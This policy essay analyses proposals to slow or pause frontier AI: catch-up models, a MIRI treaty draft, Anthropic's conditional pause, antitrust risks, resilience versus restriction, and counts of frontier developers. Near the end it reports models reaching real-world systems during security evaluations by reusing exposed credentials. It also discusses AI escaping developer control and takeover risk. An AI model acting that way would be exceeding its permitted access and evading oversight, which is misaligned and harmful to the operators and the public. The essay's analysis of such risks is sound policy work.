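Another reply is that followers depend partly on the leader's work. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), thinks people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to use for distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and less advanced algorithms to steal.

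Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what this dependence would be worth. Let a follower close the gap in two ways: by its own research, at a steady speed a, and by copying, which removes a share δ of the remaining gap every month. If the leader halts at a gap of G, there is less and less to copy, and the follower draws level after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

Suppose the leading developer halts while a follower is keeping pace six months behind. If the follower copies nothing, it catches up in six months. If half of its progress at the time of the halt comes from copying, it needs a little over eight months. At 80% it needs twelve months, and at 90% about fifteen.

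The twelve-month figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate, and Gan derives the 80% from it, so the two numbers are not independent evidence. The result also depends on the follower's resources. In Gan's fuller model, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, a follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

Researchers also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. In its illustrative numbers, the risk of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% under American rules that still keep the country ahead of China. Gan finds that slowing late can be dangerous if the rival keeps racing, because the rival may then catch up when both have very powerful systems. In Gan's model, two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a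 monthly limit on risk and a requirement to do AI research with older models, lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall risk to the world.

Grace questions whether the race is worth winning. In her "safety-or-suicide race" game, a player loses 1 unit by building powerful AI, and a sole builder takes 10 units from the other player if there is no disaster. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by matching the other. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%, while building against a rival who is already building is worthwhile up to 90%. If each player would lose 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, the first threshold drops to about 8%, but the second stays the same because the rival has already created the danger. The payoffs are invented,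 as Grace points out, but they show why a player who would prefer to leave the technology alone might still race once someone else has started.

### Rules that bind only the honest

A related objection is that cheats gain whatever honest developers give up. If a careless company six months behind ignores a limit that the leader obeys, the dangerous system still arrives six months later, built by the more careless company. Purely voluntary agreements are the most vulnerable to this. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on developers to agree on a common pace. Such an agreement would depend heavily on every important developer joining and keeping its word.

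Hardware controls depend less on honesty, since a company cannot train on chips it does not have. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, replied more broadly that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. His argument is fair if harm adds up across developers, but much weaker if a single uncontrolled system could do most of the damage.

### What each side needs to be true

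The case for imperfect restrictions depends on several conditions. The leading developers must have far more resources than developers outside the rules, efficiency must improve slowly enough for that gap to last, and safety researchers must be able to use a delay of months to lower the risk. The followers must also either depend heavily on the leaders' research or be about as careful as the leaders. Sceptics can accept that a rule would have some effect and still reject this case. If followers need only a tenfold gain in efficiency to catch up, and efficiency improves thirtyfold a year, the delay is about eight months, and a reckless rival that does its own research could use that time to take the lead.

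The rate of improvement may also change while a rule is in force, because AI systems are doing more AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, finds evidence of rapid progress towards automating that research but much less understanding of how far automation will speed up AI development. It still recommends some preparation. Suppose followers need a hundredfold efficiency gain, and efficiency triples every year for two years, then improves thirtyfold a year. The delay would be 2.7 years instead of the 4.2 expected if efficiency had kept tripling. A restriction that kept the strongest models out of AI research would help prevent that jump, provided the followers had no such models of their own.

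## The case that only a worldwide, verified limit would hold

An eight-month delay is of little use to people who think nobody should build a dangerous system until researchers know how to control it. Some of them accept nearly everything sceptics say about competition, including that a rule binding only careful companies, or only one country, would leave others free to build such systems. They conclude that the rule should bind everyone and be simple enough to check.

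The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They propose a treaty to postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but make an exception for ASI because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%.

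### How long a narrower halt would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may be a little low, since the AI Futures Project estimated that a follower six months behind would take twelve months to catch up.

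These figures support a worldwide limit only if the world needs a pause of more than about two years. In Li Gan's scenario, a developer that puts all its compute into safety needs about 17 months, so a pause by the two countries would be long enough. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. They expect making ASI safe to be very hard, and they also want time to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power. Much of the disagreement about how many countries a rule must cover comes from different estimates of how long safety research will take.

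### What the draft agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. To prevent displacement, they could offer other countries security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and withhold chips and chip-making equipment from those that refused. If a country still tried to build ASI, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

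Scher and colleagues propose making it illegal everywhere to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers have already used more than that to train models anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make future models trained within the same limit more capable.

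A developer would need approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor it. Without this band, a developer could pass off an illegal run as one just under the limit. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule quite easily, but would have to run the cluster for years to break the ban.

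The coalition would also have to find the chips that companies already own. A secret project needs a certain number of chips, not a certain share of the world's supply, so a warehouse of chips that the coalition overlooked would stay dangerous even if new production soon made them a small fraction of the total.

The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research, meant to keep the limits from becoming obsolete. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, the same 16 chips could do in 67 days what would now take them five years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, and a different approach to AI might need far less. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They believe the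 ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

### What could defeat the plan

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. Even if governments signed, a country outside the treaty might build ASI, or a member might build it in secret. Scher and colleagues find it hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. Leaders who suspected a secret project might cancel the treaty and race to build ASI themselves.

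A member could also leave openly. Because the plan lets data centres keep running existing models, a government with 300,000 H100s could quit and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten days, leaving little time for diplomacy. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder option of leaving data centres running because they thought it more politically realistic and wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI.

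They judged in late 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, and warned that delay would weaken it. Once someone has trained a system that can do much of AI research by itself, controlling training is no longer enough. Inspectors must also control what existing models do, which is more invasive.

That point is now closer. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also described an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not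 transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a research ban is enforceable because few people have the skills. A government could interview all of those people and still miss research done by AI agents on chips that the treaty allows.

### Whether stopping AI is easier than regulating it

Some supporters of a halt to AI claim that, once governments had agreed to it, a halt would be easier to enforce than regulation. They set aside the politics of reaching that agreement.

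If a treaty allows advanced AI for approved purposes, inspectors must work out what every large group of chips is doing, and governments, some of them rivals, must keep agreeing on which new uses to approve. Under a treaty that eliminates the chips altogether, any large working cluster is a violation, and a cheat needs years to build one. Supporters add that safety testing, a popular alternative, also depends on the power to stop a model, because some models may fail the tests and nobody may know how to fix them.

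This is convincing for a treaty that dismantles the hardware, but less so for the draft agreement, under which inspectors must still distinguish data centres running a model from those training a new one.

A halt may also make cheating more tempting. The only country with advanced AI gains more than a country slightly ahead of licensed rivals. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability d. Cheating does not pay as long as

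(1 − d) × G < d × L, or G/L < d/(1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would catch half of all cheats under a licensing treaty and 80% under a halt. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed the gain under the treaty, but only a quarter of the gain under the halt. The halt would therefore be easier to enforce unless it made cheating more than four times as rewarding. It might, since supporters of a halt tend to believe that ASI could give one country control over the future.

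Ease of enforcement is also only one reason to choose a policy. Someone could accept that cheating would be more common under a licensing treaty than under a halt and still prefer licensing, because a halt would postpone medicines and other benefits.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

Dario Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. In a June essay for his company, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discuss what would have to change for either to become tenable. They worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

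Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It rejects a pause by one company because that would mostly change who leads and might let the least cautious developers catch up. For a pause to be useful, several well-resourced developers in several countries would need to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. If such a system existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause when its rivals verifiably did.

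This promise commits Anthropic to fairly little while no such system exists, and it names no capability that would trigger a pause. Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. It cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build.

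Critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputed its premise, citing its own research against the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". The Future of Life Institute recalled in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that nobody had heeded its 2023 letter asking developers to pause their largest experiments.

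### The petition and the rivals' response

The AI workers' petition that followed in July, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. It did not call for a pause, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down at all could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He also thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

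The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that, in early counts, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the petition, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the petition. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the petition but found it far too mild. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

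The four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk joined the endorsement in September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the developers agreed despite competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had postponed its own sale until at least the following year.

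### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Rivals who agree to stop making a product usually break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output.

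Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model stops work and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the developers have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pauses. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract between the developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend.

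Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A safety defence might not work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices endangered the public. AI companies could argue that their product is far more dangerous, but they might spend years in court and owe three times the damage if they lost.

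On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. State attorneys general could also sue companies that followed the advice in the New York State Assembly letter, which said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

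The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. The suspicion is reasonable, because newcomers benefit if only the leaders slow down, and rules that hold newcomers back would let the leaders slow down and keep their position. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

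A statute would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit is not conspiring with its competitors. That is a reason to prefer limits that governments agree on and write into national law over a pact between companies. In June, however, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The nearest thing to a government proposal for worldwide rules came from Britain on 30 November. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check developers' work, and AI serves the public good.

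None of these would limit training compute. A country could sign the compact and let its companies build ever larger models, as long as they kept control of them. The G20 includes the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks take a long time, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law for some time.

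### The power to enforce a halt

Any authority able to stop AI development everywhere would itself be dangerous. In 2023, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote the draft agreement) warned that enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to tyranny. The draft agreement would have governments track chips, inspect data centres and monitor researchers, and a government could use all of these powers against its opponents.

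Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds an ASI it can control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. They note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, shared control and transparency.

Their comparison is persuasive if ASI is close. If it is decades away, people would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never come. Shared control also protects some countries better than others. The United States and China would watch each other closely, but a third country would have little recourse if the two of them agreed to treat it unfairly.

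The powers might also have to grow, as in the argument that falling costs turn an AI regulator into something like a world government. If the research ban failed and efficiency kept tripling every year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their plan remains tolerable only if the research ban works, and AI agents are making that ban harder to enforce.

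David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the 2023 debate, acknowledged that one could fail in several ways. Governments might never agree to a moratorium, or might agree to one full of loopholes. They might start it too late, after someone has trained a dangerous model, or set a fixed end date and cause a rush of development when the moratorium expires.

A moratorium that works could also become permanent. Scher and colleagues might require a field of safety research with years of success before lifting the moratorium they propose. But during the ban, researchers could study only existing models and new ones below the limit. If their results did not clearly carry over to stronger systems, nobody could show that it was safe to resume development.

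## The case for preparing society instead of restricting developers

Some people who agree that powerful AI will spread whatever the law says think governments should strengthen hospitals, power grids, software and laboratories instead. Someone who gets hold of a dangerous model could then do less damage with it. They call the goal resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. This work needs no treaty, and one country can begin without waiting for its rivals.

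### Narayanan and Kapoor on keeping AI scarce

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as chip export controls, developer licences and bans on open-weight models.

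They think these policies are nearly unenforceable. Many organisations have published the code, data and methods behind capable models, a rich state can easily afford the training, and criminals will ignore a licensing law. In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. They are right about copying a finished model but overstate the case for building one at the frontier, where chips are a bottleneck.

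Their more original claim is that keeping strong models scarce makes society fragile. If only a few companies may build them, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could expose them all. Worms that targeted Microsoft Windows spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran it. A country that relied on scarcity would also have few other defenses if someone leaked the weights or found a much cheaper way to train. Only the licensed companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research requires.

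Narayanan and Kapoor also expect little from safeguards inside models, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor prefer would help however AI turns out. They want early-warning systems, more technical experts in government, protection for whistleblowers, duties to report accidents, and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence. Some of these measures would place duties on developers similar to those in the American state laws. They also want more competition, more open-weight models and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these last steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend them cautiously.

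### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, concedes more to the people who want restrictions. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may make it much easier for terrorists to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she doubts that anyone could keep the necessary models from terrorists for long.

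Toner argues that falling costs put any given AI capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, within more people's reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

An adaptation buffer is the time between when a leading model first shows an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner supports better forecasting, which makes the buffer start earlier, and holding back downloadable versions, which makes it end later.

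A permanent ban has to hold forever, and if people rely on it and prepare nothing, they are as exposed when it fails as they were when it began. Under Toner's approach, everyone expects the restriction to lapse, so the outcome depends on how much they have fixed by then.

### A buffer that has just opened

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes, and its median cost was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network, so the test does not show whether a well-run company would have detected the intrusion.

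For now, people can use GPT-6.2 Astra only through servers where OpenAI can refuse requests and ban accounts. That protection ends once an open-weight model has the same ability, because users can remove its safeguards. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in July, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, expects them to match the new ability during 2027.

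Before then, software makers need to use the strongest models to help find the flaws in their products, and issue patches. They have made a good start. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

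A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and installing patches takes longer than producing them. Each organisation also has to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace those it cannot patch, and test its backups. The NCSC wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours, which is far beyond what many hospitals and schools can manage.

Suppose a hospital group has 400 exposed systems to patch, replace or disconnect, its staff can deal with 40 a month, and the buffer lasts six months. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on starting early:

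| Case | Systems fixed in time | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start at once | 240 | 160 |
| Staff start two months late | 160 | 240 |
| The open-weight model arrives two months later | 320 | 80 |
| Staff work 50% faster | 360 | 40 |

If the group is late, it will have to finish the work while attackers search for the remaining vulnerabilities. Cost will not stop them, since breaking into a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000 at the median price in AISI's test, and an open-weight model may be cheaper to run. In July, an attempt on an easier simulated network cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model whose performance it matched.

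### The attacks of autumn 2026

By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. Resold access matters for Toner's idea because it gives some attackers access to models before the buffer is supposed to end. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

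AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

This is fairly good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Attackers got the models anyway, and the defences organisations already use against human hackers were still the right ones. But the victims could have adopted those defences years earlier and had not. The NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief*, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

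The autumn attacks were also an easy test for defenders, since the tools gave attackers no new abilities. AISI's simulated network followed many recommended security practices, but the newest models still got in. The NCSC cautions against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, defenders will face a much harder test when the current buffer ends than they did in the autumn.

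AI may also help defenders less than Narayanan and Kapoor hoped. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that free access to them mostly strengthened defence. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more, at least at first. An attacker's software can detect at once whether a break-in has worked. A defender's software often gets no such signal, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step. Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. Defenders cannot, so the slow adoption that reassures Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs should concern them when it comes to security.

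They argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order and leave them to bear the cost. Doubts about whether governments can coordinate a restriction therefore apply to this programme too. Its one advantage over a ban is that a single failure need not undo everyone else's work. A hospital that secures its network is safer even if the one across town does nothing.

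### Biological weapons

Kapoor and Narayanan would treat biological attacks in much the same way. They would screen orders for synthetic biology products, track dangerous materials, and have trusted experts look for gaps in the checks, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Toner adds disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens.

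Biological defence is slow, and a failure may kill a great many people. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, whereas the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Screening is also a restriction, on laboratory supplies instead of AI, and it has the same weakness, since one careless supplier may be enough to defeat it. We can therefore learn little from the autumn cyberattacks about whether preparation would work against biological threats.

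Restricting models might not work any better. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect their misuse or enforce safeguards, so an approach copied from nuclear inspections is no longer sufficient. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, more than a year of it has passed.

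### Systems that escape human control

An adaptation buffer does not protect against a danger that arrives with the first system. If a leading model escapes its developer's control, the harm begins in that developer's data centre, perhaps months before anyone can download an equivalent model. Toner leaves this risk out of her argument because, she reasons, people have long experience with new tools reaching those who would misuse them, but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

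Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI speculative, but they still address the risk. They expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail at unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They also think that secure infrastructure would protect people from both criminals and a rogue AI.

Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to the case for preparing society. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Ordinary precautions could have stopped many of these break-ins. However, they happened during testing, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover bad behaviour safely. A much more capable system might also exploit weaknesses that no defender knows about. Anyone who thinks such a system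 is likely will want limits on the leading developers, even if hospitals patch their software well.

### Combining preparation with delay

Preparation and delay work well together against misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 academic paper, called adaptation "a crucial complement" to changing what models can do. In the hospital example, an extra two months halves the number of exposed systems only because the staff keep securing them.

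The people in this debate disagree less than their slogans suggest. Toner favours keeping new abilities out of downloadable models for a limited time, and thinks chip export controls could realistically reduce the number of developers at the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan call those controls a modest intervention, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. That time may be short, though. Even if the hospital group learned of a new ability on the first day of the voluntary American review, which lasts at most 30 days, it could fix only 40 of its 400 systems before the review ended.

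A temporary delay also avoids much of the problem of a regulator that keeps growing. Officials would watch the leading developers, hold back each dangerous ability for some months, and then stop trying to contain it.

Open-weight models are harder to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of them, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but an open release gives attackers and defenders the same new abilities on the same day. Toner would delay such releases, which helps organisations that have access to a leading closed model or can prepare without one. A small hospital without that access or the staff to prepare may gain very little from the delay.

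## How many developers can build powerful AI, and how fast the number grows

The case against restrictions rests on the assumption that many actors can defect. The number depends on what a rule forbids. A cap on the most capable models has to bind the few leading companies that can train models nobody else can match. A ban on a particular capability has to bind their followers too, because they build something equivalent a few months later. A rule about what people do with published weights has to reach every user who can run or modify them.

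### The leaders

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta are the five companies with the computing power to lead. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025) named them in June 2025 as the only companies that had frontier computing and were trying to build AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and models, chose the same five in September 2026 for *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so no other company seems to have joined them in those fifteen months.

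The cost of developing frontier AI is rising. *Musings* puts the cost of a frontier training cluster at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the world has enough AI hardware for a sixth leading developer, if one company could pay for enough of it at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five leaders together probably used less than half. Cloud companies own much of the rest and rent it out. These shares are rough, and they are least certain for Google DeepMind and Meta (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and 72% of the world's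 AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, where one government could regulate it.

### How many models cross the legal thresholds

Training a model above a compute threshold costs far less than leading the field. If we assume an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and a run of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would cost about $50 million at this rate. That is consistent with Amodei's statement that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Leading developers spend billions because most of their research compute goes to experiments, and the final training run is only a small part of the work.

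In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Twelve developers had built the 33, and the top five had built 23 of them. The other seven developers included Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. Only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

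When a developer discloses enough, Epoch AI calculates training compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise, it often infers compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tested this second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated to be near a threshold could be on either side of it.

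There is no reliable count of developers able to build powerful AI as of December 2026. Our World in Data publishes Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train notable models. The highest is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

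Older forecasts expected the count to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from 2025, predicted between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made three projections for models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 |
| Median | 30 | 235 |
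| Aggressive | 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, would follow roughly the same distribution as they had since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold.

The first step looks too high so far. In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, that would give about 5 × 10^27 by September 2026. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a fifth of that. This comparison may overstate the gap, because Grok-3 was unusually large for its time and a bigger model may be among those without an estimate. Still, some flagship models have been smaller than the forecast would suggest. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it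 calls the figure speculative.

The forecast also implies that a regulator would have far fewer models to watch if it raised its compute threshold as the largest training runs grew. In a typical past year, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. On the median trend, that number reaches 11 by 2030, while the number above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP passes 200.

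### The followers

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax in China and Amazon in the United States build models that compete with the leaders' recent ones. Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei have trained models above 10^25 FLOP. That makes about ten followers, though others might use a different cutoff.

Several of these developers have stayed under the legal thresholds. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as xAI's Grok 4 (147), which had used nearly ninety times as much compute six months earlier. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, but GPT-5 scored only 150 with about eleven times Kimi's compute. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered both American models but not the Chinese one.

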